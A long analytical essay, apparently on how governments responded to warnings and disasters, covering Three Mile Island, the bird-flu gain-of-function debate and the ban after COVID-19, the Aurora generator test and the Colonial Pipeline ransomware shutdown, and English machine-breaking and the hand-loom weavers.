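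The NRC had already stopped issuing licences while it planned its own reforms. It required instruments that showed the relief valve's true position, and made licensing stricter for senior operators. It had begun placing resident inspectors at plants in 1977, and now extended the programme to every operating plant. It opened an office to collect reports of malfunctions and pass on the lessons. From August 1980, a new plant needed a satisfactory emergency plan to get a licence. The plan had to cover direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles and contaminated food within about fifty.

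Within nine months of the accident, the power companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. It started work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million a year. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, a history that the NRC sponsored, writes that the companies paid for it because another serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them, and because they hoped that policing themselves would keep the government out of their management. INPO rated plants against its standards and pressured executives whose plants did badly. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators routinely slept on duty. INPO then successfully pressed the owner's board to replace the company's top managers.

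### Why both accidents drew a strong response

Americans responded more to what might have happened to them than to the harm done. Thalidomide injured thousands of children, but few of them were American, and nobody could measure any physical injury to the public at Three Mile Island, so for most Americans both accidents were more like near misses. People could also picture a nuclear disaster, because *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a dangerous nuclear plant, had opened in more than 600 cinemas 12 days before the Pennsylvania accident. In the film, a physicist claims that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Families near Three Mile Island then spent five days waiting to hear whether they should leave.

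An earlier incident suggests how much publicity mattered. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also mistakenly turned off emergency cooling, but one of them noticed the leak in time and closed a backup valve. A senior engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident elsewhere, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. It sent none in the 13 months before Three Mile Island. The NRC also failed to act on what it knew. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

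Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island offered nearly the same technical lesson, but only Three Mile Island, which frightened the public, changed the industry. The effect of public fear is hard to isolate because the accident also wrecked an expensive reactor, which would have got power companies' attention even without press coverage. Still, experts who understood the near miss at Davis-Besse could not get their own organisations to act on it.

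It also helped that the FDA and the NRC were already responsible for these dangers and had staff and legal powers. Investigators could identify faults that the agencies knew how to correct, and after the investigations few people disputed what had caused the birth defects or the meltdown. Reformers could also build on Kefauver's bill, which was already in the Senate, and on the NRC's inspectors, who were already at some plants.

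### Whether the accident stopped reactor building

The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* shows that orders for nuclear plants in the United States had collapsed years before the Three Mile Island accident, although people often say that the accident ended the construction of plants there.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
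| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

In the four years before the Three Mile Island accident, power companies ordered 13 reactors (11 by Walker's count) and cancelled 37. The oil crisis of 1973 had raised fuel prices and worsened inflation, so borrowing became expensive just as demand for electricity began growing more slowly than forecast. Nuclear plants suffered most because they cost so much to build. Public opposition was also growing before 1979.

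The case for blaming the accident rests on cancelled orders. From 1979 on, companies cancelled 71 plants they had already ordered, compared with 53 before, and they ordered no new ones through 2003. New safety rules raised the cost of unfinished plants, and the public became more hostile to nuclear power. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* calls the accident a major setback, but this industry body attributes the long gap in new construction largely to cheaper gas and to delays in the 1970s and 1980s. Companies also finished many reactors, and the number with full operating licences rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990.

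The Three Mile Island accident probably contributed to the cancellation of some half-built plants, but it did not cause the collapse in reactor orders. It may have prevented a recovery in the 1980s, though high interest rates and huge cost overruns would have discouraged buyers anyway.

### Whether the response was excessive

Some critics think the country overreacted. In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney objects that the official inquiries assumed that an accident with no detectable radiation harm was intolerable. If the worst accident in the industry's history hurt nobody, one could reasonably conclude that the safety design worked. Making nuclear power more expensive can also harm people, because a company that gives up on a reactor may burn coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills people every year even without accidents.

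The Kemeny Commission warned that rules could become so long and complex that they made plants less safe, because companies would treat compliance as if it were safety. Members of Congress had warned that the emergency planning rule would let local governments block a plant by refusing to cooperate. This happened at Shoreham on Long Island, where state and county officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The finished plant got its full licence in April 1989, shut two months later and never restarted.

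Critics say much the same about the drug law. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls it "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that made drug development inefficient. The paper points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the animals laboratories use most, so routine animal tests would have missed the danger. That is a stronger argument for better tests than against requiring tests. Delay is the more serious problem. Regulators who approve a harmful drug will see the injured patients, whereas people who die waiting for a good drug are hard to identify, so public pressure mostly pushes regulators towards caution. Expensive trials also made drugs for rare diseases less worthwhile to develop, and people began calling them "orphan" drugs.

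The commission concluded that the small radiation dose from Three Mile Island did not show that the margin of safety was large. It thought the containment building would probably have held even if the whole core had melted, but admitted that its calculations were approaching the limits of engineering knowledge. The people in charge had incomplete information during the accident, and Walker thinks officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known the core had melted. Although there were no casualties, the commission put the accident's direct cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

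Several measures of plant safety, including the number of emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation, improved steadily after the mid-1980s. Reactors also slowly became more productive. According to the Energy Information Administration, they produced less than 60% of their maximum output every year from 1979 to 1987, then passed 70% in 1991 and 88% in 2000. Because this gain took so long to appear, it is hard to credit entirely to rules from 1980, but it is evidence against the idea that the reforms crippled the plants already running.

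The objection is strongest against the expensive rebuilding and delays at unfinished plants, and weakest against the changes that addressed what had gone wrong. The commission judged that a few fairly cheap control room improvements would have made the accident much easier to manage. Passing on the engineer's memo about Davis-Besse would have cost almost nothing.

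## The 2011 bird flu experiments and COVID-19

After thalidomide and Three Mile Island, few people disputed what had gone wrong, and an agency with legal powers was already in charge. Neither was true of research on dangerous viruses. In 2011 two laboratories showed, without hurting anyone, that people could make a deadly bird flu spread between mammals. The COVID-19 pandemic, which began eight years later, killed millions, and scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started it. Several American officials and scientists had to respond to both.

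### What the ferret experiments showed

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that mainly infects birds. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, most of them from poultry. It hardly ever passed from one person to another, and some scientists thought it might be unable to. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus in secure laboratories and found that it could then spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use because flu affects them much as it affects people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, helped pay for both projects.

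The results were good evidence that nothing in H5N1's biology stops it from spreading among mammals. They were weaker evidence about people, and the ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die of it. The experiments also did not show how likely the same change was in nature. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubted that such findings would hold for long, because flu evolves quickly. He pointed to a mutation that had crippled a common flu strain in the laboratory. As the strain kept evolving outside the laboratory, the same mutation became helpful to it, and a drug-resistant version spread around the world.

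People also disagreed about which danger the experiments had revealed. Kawaoka thought they showed that countries should stockpile H5N1 vaccine in case a similar virus evolved naturally. Critics worried more that the laboratory-made virus might escape, or that someone might use the published papers to make it. A demonstration of this kind partly creates the danger it reveals, because it produces both the virus and written instructions for making it.

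### Three years from the demonstration to a funding pause

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended publishing the two papers without some of the details. A few months later, officials called the board back to read new drafts, one of which a foreign government considered too risky to post or email. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that redaction was no longer realistic by then, so members had to choose between publishing the papers in full or not at all. NIH's director, Francis Collins, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, argued for publication. The board approved both papers, Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public health argument compelling, but he remembers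 sitting in the airport afterwards, exhausted, thinking about what would happen if something went wrong.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments of this type. They kept to it for a year before lifting it themselves. It delayed their work but did not bind anyone else. In 2012 the US government also began reviewing research it funded that could do harm if misused.

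Fauci wrote that year that the benefits outweighed the risks, because a pandemic was more likely to start in nature. In *The Fauci factor*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson replies that nobody had compared the risks with the benefits beforehand, and that the government commissioned a large study only after the controversy began. He also mocks the idea that the work could predict pandemics, since the next one came from a coronavirus. His complaint about timing seems fair, but one pandemic is weak evidence that the work can't help predict others.

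A series of laboratory accidents then drew a stronger response than the experiments had. In June 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax. On July 1 someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room at NIH, and soon afterwards news broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped out a dangerous flu virus. About 20 people, most of them academics, were already due to meet in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that month to discuss laboratory safety, and reporters phoned them during the meeting. Some attendees wanted a moratorium, but the group settled for a statement calling for a proper comparison of the risks and benefits of future experiments. Hundreds of scientists signed it, and hundreds of others signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards.

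In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and some coronaviruses. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the worrying kind makes a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading. The pause came three years after the ferret experiments but only about three months after the accidents, none of which involved an enhanced virus. The careless handling of familiar germs gave an opening to people who were worried about enhanced viruses, much as the Cuban crisis helped a test ban that diplomats had already drafted.

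Lipsitch and his co-author Alison Galvani had tried to put a number on the risk that year. Records from American high-containment laboratories suggested about two infections among staff for every 1,000 laboratory-years. If ten laboratories work on enhanced viruses for ten years, the chance of at least one infected worker is

1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%.

Most infected workers would probably not start an outbreak, but one could be enough if nobody is immune to the flu strain. Some prominent virologists replied that the pair had misread the infection data and overstated the danger. Kawaoka also doubted that researchers could answer the same questions with the safer methods the pair recommended.

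The pause also stopped some harmless work. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, had to stop all his laboratory's research on seasonal flu, although he was not proposing to create a new virus. In 2017 the government lifted the pause and replaced it with case-by-case review by a committee whose members it did not name.

### What governments built after COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic caused between 15 million and 35 million excess deaths. Vaccines were the most impressive response. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, the American company Moderna injected its first volunteer about nine weeks later, and regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine that December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop. Researchers had already worked on mRNA for decades, but the pandemic brought the money for the huge trials and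 the factories. Vaccine makers can now change the genetic sequence in a proven design instead of starting again.

Surveillance also improved. In September 2020 the CDC set up a national system for detecting the virus in sewage, which can reveal an outbreak before many people get tested. The system grew to more than a thousand sites, and health departments have since used it to look for other diseases, including H5N1. These gains have lasted, and someone who thinks the main lesson of COVID-19 was to detect and treat the next disease faster could reasonably say that governments heeded part of it.

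Governments did much less to pay for prevention. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on preparing for pandemics, under 2% of the more than $4 trillion Congress had approved in relief. Congress funded neither that plan nor a larger one the following year. Cheap measures such as stockpiling masks and cleaning the air in public buildings made little progress. The World Bank's Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare, attracted about $2 billion in its first two years, although the bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated the shortfall at about $10 billion a year. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

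Governments also negotiated a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2025 after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. Its hardest question is who gets vaccines. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share in return for handing over samples of new pathogens. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make in a pandemic. Negotiators left the details to an annex, which they were supposed to finish by May 2026. No country can sign or ratify the agreement until the member states adopt the annex, and 60 countries must ratify it before it takes effect. The United States withdrew from the talks and then left WHO in January 2026. The agreement asks countries to manage laboratory risks but does not prohibit any research.

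### Whether the pandemic led to limits on risky research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind *If Anyone Builds It*, treats COVID-19 as a warning that the world failed to act on. Biosecurity experts had worried for years that a virus would escape from a laboratory, and the pandemic might have started that way. MIRI argues that banning the riskiest experiments would have sacrificed little, because few people do them and they have produced almost nothing useful. Even a remote chance that such work had killed millions should, in its view, have been enough to justify a ban. Yet MIRI wrote that in August 2025 gain-of-function research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, and that the subject had become so political that a ban might be harder to get than before.

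The arithmetic behind this is sound, given its assumptions. If the chance that an enhanced virus caused the pandemic is only 2%, the expected toll from that possibility is still 300,000 to 700,000 deaths, a large toll to weigh against a few laboratories' grants. But the 2% has to be the chance that scientists had enhanced the virus. A researcher could also have caught an unmodified virus from a bat or a stored sample, which a ban on gain-of-function work would not have prevented. The claim that the research is worthless is also disputed, and the harm from a ban depends on how much ordinary virology it restricts.

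Existing limits were already a burden for some researchers. One team had put mutations that seemed to help the COVID-19 virus thrive in people into a weakened version of the original strain, and found that the altered virus replicated better and made animals sicker. In February 2022 the team applied to NIH for funding to study why. NIH sent the proposal for special review, and the team spent hundreds of hours answering questions without a template. The review committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Imperiale thought he would need to know more to judge how risky the work was, but he had no doubt that the review was too slow.

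In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy, due to take effect in May 2025, that would send more kinds of experiment to outside review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function projects until it was in place. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy, and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virology. MIRI's description was roughly right when it appeared, though the United States had by then begun to suspend projects.

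That is less true now. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and more than ten months late, bans federal funding for work likely to produce any of seven results if the work could seriously harm society. The results include making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's protection, and recreating an extinct virus. The ban covers all biological agents, whereas earlier rules mostly relied on lists. A single review board outside the funding agencies handles uncertain cases, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition. The policy is costly, binding on anyone who wants federal grants, and aimed at the danger that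 Fouchier and Kawaoka had demonstrated 15 years earlier.

The ban still has large gaps. It applies only to research that the government pays for, and according to the policy, stopping all such work by Americans would take new legislation. Universities that receive federal money must report dangerous experiments funded by others but need not end them. Designing a pathogen entirely on a computer remains legal and fundable, unless it involves a country or institution on a list of security concerns. The United States urges other countries to stop such research but has no agreement with them to do so.

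Scientists also disagree about what the text forbids. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for over a decade, thinks agencies could apply it too permissively or too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His concern is understandable, because the policy lists dangerous gain-of-function research as prohibited but adds in a footnote that the benefits for new medicines should be weighed against the harms. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the government wanted to chill infectious disease research in general. ASM (2026), the microbiologists' professional society, warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*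 that the country should spend money on safer facilities and training instead.

The projects already on hold give these critics some support. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, counts 40 that stopped in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd target for a rule inspired by pandemics.

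The policy gives agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance to universities, although another passage allows 180. In late November, Harvard Medical School's running list of new rules, *Immediate*, recorded no NIH guidance on the ban and showed the suspended projects as still paused. Some less contentious measures were further along. In August, NIH (2026) published draft safety rules covering all biohazards, to replace guidelines that date back nearly 50 years. On November 13, it told the scientists it funds that from July 2027 they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy.

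### How a disputed origin split the response

In June 2025 a WHO expert group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source for COVID-19, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had not handed over early genetic sequences or records of work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories. In January the CIA had said, with low confidence, that it thought a research-related origin was more likely. The people who could probably settle the question have strong reasons not to, and the same may be true of other disasters where the suspect holds the records.

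The dispute matters because each account calls for a different remedy. If the virus came from animals at a market, governments should control the wildlife trade and watch for new infections in people who handle animals. If it escaped from a laboratory's collection of natural viruses, they should improve safety in laboratories and on collecting trips. A ban on enhancing viruses addresses only the possibility that scientists had enhanced this one. A cautious government might have done all three before the dispute was settled. But people tended to back the remedy that matched their own account and treat the others as a distraction.

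American officials were also awkwardly placed to lead, because critics suspected the people who would normally have proposed tighter rules. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had used NIH money for coronavirus research. Fauci and Collins had taken part in private discussions that acknowledged a leak was possible, and the public learned of these more than a year later, through a lawsuit. None of this proved anything about where the virus came from, but by 2021 talk of a cover-up had made laboratory safety a partisan issue.

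Late that year Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, introduced a bill to cut off funding for gain-of-function research, and his press release attacked Fauci and "Communist China". Florida passed restrictions in 2023. Dozens of virologists wrote that congressional hearings could feed an "anti-science, fear-based movement", and one of them, Felicia Goodrum, said many colleagues had grown hesitant to speak publicly, mostly because they feared harassment. Bryce Nickels, a co-founder of Biosafety Now, saw no reason to be polite, since he thought research had killed millions of people and nothing had changed.

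The parties briefly moved closer. At a hearing in May 2024, Democrats joined Republicans in questioning the head of EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed NIH money to the Wuhan institute, and the Biden administration suspended the group's grants two weeks later. That September, a Senate committee approved Republican Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, which would have given an independent board a veto over risky federally funded experiments. The committee's Democratic chairman called the bill a good compromise. Others feared the board would have power over far too much of biology, and the full Senate did not pass the bill before the session ended.

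So the ban came as an executive policy, mainly through politicians who suspected a lab leak. They treated the disputed origin as a reason to act, which suggests that uncertainty about a cause does not always prevent a response. The dispute may also make the response less durable. The bioethicist Nicholas Evans said the 2024 policy was "like smoke" compared with a law, and Trump ordered its replacement the following May. Another president could replace the 2026 ban too, especially one whose supporters think the virus came from a market. The case for limits does not depend on the origin of COVID-19, because Lipsitch and Galvani made their estimate five years before the disease appeared, and proof that the virus came from an animal would not change it.

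## The Aurora generator test and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Officials responding to COVID-19 could not be sure what had caused it, but two events in American infrastructure security had clear causes. In March 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by remote command to show that hackers could physically damage the power grid. In May 2021 criminals broke into the business computers of a fuel company, Colonial Pipeline. They damaged no machinery, but the company shut its pipeline and much of the Southeast ran short of petrol. Regulators issued advice after the generator test and orders after the break-in.

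### The film of the generator

The Department of Homeland Security ran the Idaho test, code-named Aurora. Researchers at the national laboratories could already hack into the control systems that power companies used. But many people in the industry doubted that an intruder could break the equipment itself, according to a specialist's blog at Control Global, a trade publication. Industry experts planned the test and installed the 27-ton generator the way a power company would. In the film, the generator shakes, smokes and seizes up.

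The test proved that someone with access to the controls could destroy a heavy machine remotely. It did not show how easily an outsider could get that access at a working power station, or whether anyone could wreck many generators at once. People familiar with the experiment told CNN that the same attack would work on the huge generators that supply the grid. Some experts feared a coordinated attack could do damage that would take months to repair.

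At first very few people knew about this. Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political* recounts that the department briefed power companies at an invitation-only meeting. Members of Congress had closed briefings. In late September 2007 someone leaked the film to the press. CNN broadcast part of it and, at the department's request, left out some details of how the attack worked. On October 17 a House subcommittee held a public hearing on the danger.

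### What the power companies did about it

On June 21, three months before the leak, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) had sent power companies an advisory listing short-, medium- and long-term precautions. NERC is a non-profit that writes and enforces the industry's reliability rules under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a government agency, but it could not make anyone follow an advisory. NERC did not even have a contact list for all of the roughly 1,800 owners, operators and users of the grid.

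At the October hearing a NERC official, David Whiteley, testified that the precautions were in place or under way on about 75% of the transmission grid. He said these were hard numbers. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2008), the record of a second hearing the following May, describes the committee's attempt to verify the figure. The subcommittee asked for the survey behind it, and NERC produced one dated October 19, two days after Whiteley had testified. NERC then told the committee's staff that the figure came from conversations at a September meeting in St. Louis. The committee wrote to the attendees. Almost 20 replied, and according to Representative Bill Pascrell, none mentioned discussing the precautions with NERC.

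Richard Sergel, NERC's chief executive, told the second hearing that his staff had interviewed companies before October, but said he would have to check where. He accepted blame for NERC's failure to be clear. Pascrell called the testimony "fibs" and wanted to look into holding NERC in contempt. The chairman, James Langevin, said it would be hard to find a more "disorganized, ineffective response" to a national security problem.

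By then NERC had a new figure from a written survey, which showed that companies had completed or begun 94% of the short- and medium-term precautions. But companies could answer only "complete", "in progress" or "not performing", so one that had barely started could truthfully answer "in progress". The energy commission wanted to know which equipment each company had protected and how. It planned to make every company report this, but trade associations worried that the answers might not stay secret, and the commission settled for voluntary interviews.

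The commission's staff talked to more than 20 companies, usually for six to eight hours each. All had made some progress in following the advisory, but their actions varied widely because each had interpreted the threat differently. Joseph Kelliher, the commission's chairman, thought his findings and NERC's 94% could both be true, since the questions in the two surveys were different.

The interviews support a milder verdict than Langevin's. Every company asked for more information about how the attack worked and how to stop it. The government had kept the details from the public, and apparently from many of the engineers who needed them. A description good enough to help defenders would also help attackers, which was much the same problem that biosecurity officials faced in 2012 with the bird flu papers. The secrecy ended by accident in 2014, when the department released the film and 840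 pages of documents to a man who had asked about a different Operation Aurora, a series of foreign cyberattacks, as Waltman recounts in *Aurora*.

### Quick advice or slow rules

Kelliher told the subcommittee that the law gave him two bad options. An advisory was quick but voluntary. A mandatory standard could take years, because industry volunteers had to draft it, publish it for comment and put it to an industry vote. The commission could approve the result or send it back, but could not rewrite it. Even the emergency process could take 60 days, and it would reveal the weakness to anyone who wanted to exploit it. Congress had designed the system after blackouts that began when trees touched power lines, a kind of failure that public notice could not make worse.

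The commission approved eight mandatory cybersecurity standards in January 2008, ten months after the test. NERC had submitted them in August 2006, before the test, so they were not written in response to Aurora. They would not take full effect until the end of 2010. NERC's version let companies use "reasonable business judgment" and skip some steps if they recorded that they accepted the risk. The commission ordered NERC to remove both exceptions.

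Companies also decided for themselves which of their equipment was critical, and most of the rules covered only that equipment. Security experts complained that some companies claimed to have no critical equipment. Sergel denied that this was a loophole, saying NERC's auditors would question a company that listed nothing.

In October 2010, more than three years after the test, NERC issued a firmer alert on Aurora, though it was still a recommendation. NERC's head of security still saw a gap in protection. NERC had by then built a proper contact list and a system for grading its warnings. But the test did not lead to a binding rule on the weakness it had exposed, so by the standard applied to thalidomide and Three Mile Island, the government did not heed it.

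### The pipeline shutdown

Colonial's pipeline runs more than 5,500 miles from Houston to New York Harbor and supplies about 45% of the petrol and diesel used on the East Coast, according to S&P Global (2021). The attackers used ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. The ransomware hit the company's billing systems but never reached the pipeline's controls. Colonial shut the pipeline down itself on May 7 and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. It began restarting the pipeline on May 12, but by then drivers were queuing and panic buying, prices had jumped, and the White House was involved.

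On May 27, less than three weeks after the shutdown, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) announced the first mandatory cybersecurity rules for American pipelines. The TSA is responsible for pipeline security as well as airline passenger screening. According to JD Supra, the directive required companies to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 12 hours, name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and assess their own weaknesses within 30 days.

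These duties mostly gave the government information. A second directive, issued on July 20, required the owners of critical pipelines to protect themselves by taking specific measures against ransomware and other known threats, writing a recovery plan and reviewing the design of their networks, according to a summary from the National Security Archive (2021). Both directives were binding and addressed the danger the attack had revealed, and the government issued them within eleven weeks of the attack.

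The broader response has been much slower. In March 2022 President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which will require companies in 16 sectors, from dams to banking, to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns after the Colonial attack and SolarWinds, an earlier spying campaign that reached federal agencies through a software supplier. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the matter seem more urgent.

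But the duties apply only once CISA issues a detailed rule, which it has not done. It published a draft in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, then missed its own target of September 2026. It sent a final version to the White House on October 1, and the White House was still reviewing it on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, nearly six years after the shutdown. Until then, most private companies can choose not to report an attack, including one that AI agents carry out.

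There are good reasons for some of the delay. The rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to *US* (Poireault, 2026), and many of them already report incidents to other agencies. They asked CISA for a narrower scope, clearer definitions and less duplication. The TSA's first order covered far fewer companies and came while people still remembered the fuel queues, whereas CISA has had to negotiate the details of the wider rule long after most drivers forgot them.

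### Why the second response was faster

The two events are weak evidence that real disruptions prompt action and demonstrations don't, because they were 14 years apart and officials had much more to build on by 2021. Electricity companies already had mandatory standards, and several people had called for the same in pipelines. In April, a month before the attack, the Department of Energy had begun a 100-day effort to improve the energy sector's cybersecurity, as Little, Cook and colleagues (2021) note in *Mandatory Homeland Security Cybersecurity Directive*. The shutdown may only have brought forward rules that were coming anyway. The Aurora film was presumably part of what had worried people in the meantime, so it may deserve some credit for the 2021 rules, though nobody can say how much.

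The regulators also had different powers. In an emergency, the TSA could issue an order without asking the industry to draft it or vote on it. Kelliher's commission could not have done that in 2007, however severe the disruption. This difference explains much of why the pipeline rules took weeks rather than years.

The Colonial Pipeline shutdown must have largely determined when the TSA acted. Congress had given the agency authority over pipeline security in 2007, the year of the Aurora test, but it relied on voluntary guidelines for 14 years, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines* (2021). It then issued a binding order less than three weeks after the shutdown, though neither its powers nor the general level of concern had changed that much since April.

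The shutdown could have done this by frightening people or by informing them. The Idaho engineers were on the government's side, and although they had shown that an attack could work, nobody knew whether a hostile group would try one. Colonial's attackers were criminals, and they showed that a company supplying nearly half the East Coast's fuel was not ready for them. Even a regulator who wasn't frightened by the news coverage could reasonably have taken the shutdown more seriously than the test.

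Two attacks in Ukraine count against this as a full explanation. In December 2015, hackers broke into the systems of three electricity distributors and caused a brief blackout. A year later, attackers briefly took a substation outside Kyiv offline and seem to have intended much longer-lasting damage. Both attacks were technically more serious than the one on Colonial because the hackers reached the grid itself and deliberately cut the power. They were also better evidence for the Aurora film's warning, since they showed that somebody was willing to attack a power grid. Yet they drew less public notice than Colonial, and the TSA left its pipeline guidelines voluntary for more than four years after the second attack.

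Ukraine differs from the United States in too many ways for this to be conclusive. Americans could see the attacks as part of somebody else's conflict with Russia, and a blackout of a few hours is no worse than one caused by a bad storm. Still, disruption to daily life at home most likely moved American officials more than the sophistication of an attack or the physical damage it could do.

The queues also led to protections against other kinds of attack. The July directive covered the computers that run pumps and valves as well as those in the office, although Colonial's attackers had reached only the office ones. It did not protect generators, but it required pipeline companies to guard against intruders reaching their machinery, the general danger that the Idaho engineers had filmed in 2007.

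## Machine-breaking in England and the China shock

The Colonial shutdown disrupted millions of lives within a week, whereas machines and imports usually take jobs away over years or decades, and mostly in a few places. In the early nineteenth century, English textile workers and farm labourers lost much of their income to machines. From the 1990s, American factory workers lost much of theirs to imports from China. Economists have measured that upheaval better than any other in modern labour markets, though its cause was trade rather than automation. Governments often reacted quickly to the unrest that job losses caused, but slowly or not at all to the losses themselves.

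### The Luddites

On March 11, 1811, armed workers attacked a stocking factory in Arnold, near Nottingham. They broke a new type of knitting machine, or frame, that made wide fabric for cheap stockings. They said they took their orders from a General Ludd, who did not exist. In 1812 the attacks spread to the woollen mills of Yorkshire and the cotton mills around Manchester. The Luddites also petitioned and protested in public, according to the National Archives' *Record revealed*. The historian Randall quotes a letter that complained about pay and threatened to set fire to places with shearing frames, which finished woollen cloth.

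The government eventually sent some 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO. The Victorian Web finds no political motive or national organisation behind the attacks, but ministers had some reason for fear because much of the army was away fighting Napoleon. On March 20, 1812, a year after the first attack, Parliament passed *The Frame Breaking Act*, under which breaking a machine could be punished by death. According to its preamble, the existing penalties had been "found ineffectual". The main wave of attacks ended that December, partly because of the troops and partly because trade improved, and smaller ones continued until 1816.

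Parliament responded quickly with binding law, but the law protected the machines, whereas the workers had been trying to warn the government about their wages. If the larger danger was a general uprising, the government arguably did heed the warning.

### The hand-loom weavers

Weavers did very well out of machinery at first. Spinning machines made yarn cheap from the 1770s, so merchants needed far more people to weave it, and by the early nineteenth century one in ten British men wove cotton. Many spinners who lost work became weavers. Economists who had watched this happen came to think machinery would always be fairly painless. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery "did not lessen the demand for ...".

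By then the weavers' wages had collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put the average at 240 old pence a week in 1806, about twice what cotton factories paid. It fell to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in the early 1820s, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Yet the number of weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and was still about that high in the early 1830s. Some valued their independence too much to work in a factory, but most had no better work to go to.

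Wages had already more than halved by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, so the machines do not fully explain the early part of this fall. Weaving was also easy to learn and needed little equipment, so newcomers kept crowding into the trade. Power looms mattered more afterwards. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could produce up to 15 times as much as a cottage weaver, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms.

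High wages also helped bring the machines into use. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that the first commercial power loom, patented in 1803, made about 35 passes of the thread a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. The loom was worth buying only because hand weavers had become so expensive. If they had earned only a building labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed to make about 64 passes a minute to be worth buying, a speed engineers did not reach until 1822. By the mid-nineteenth century, however, building labourers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers.

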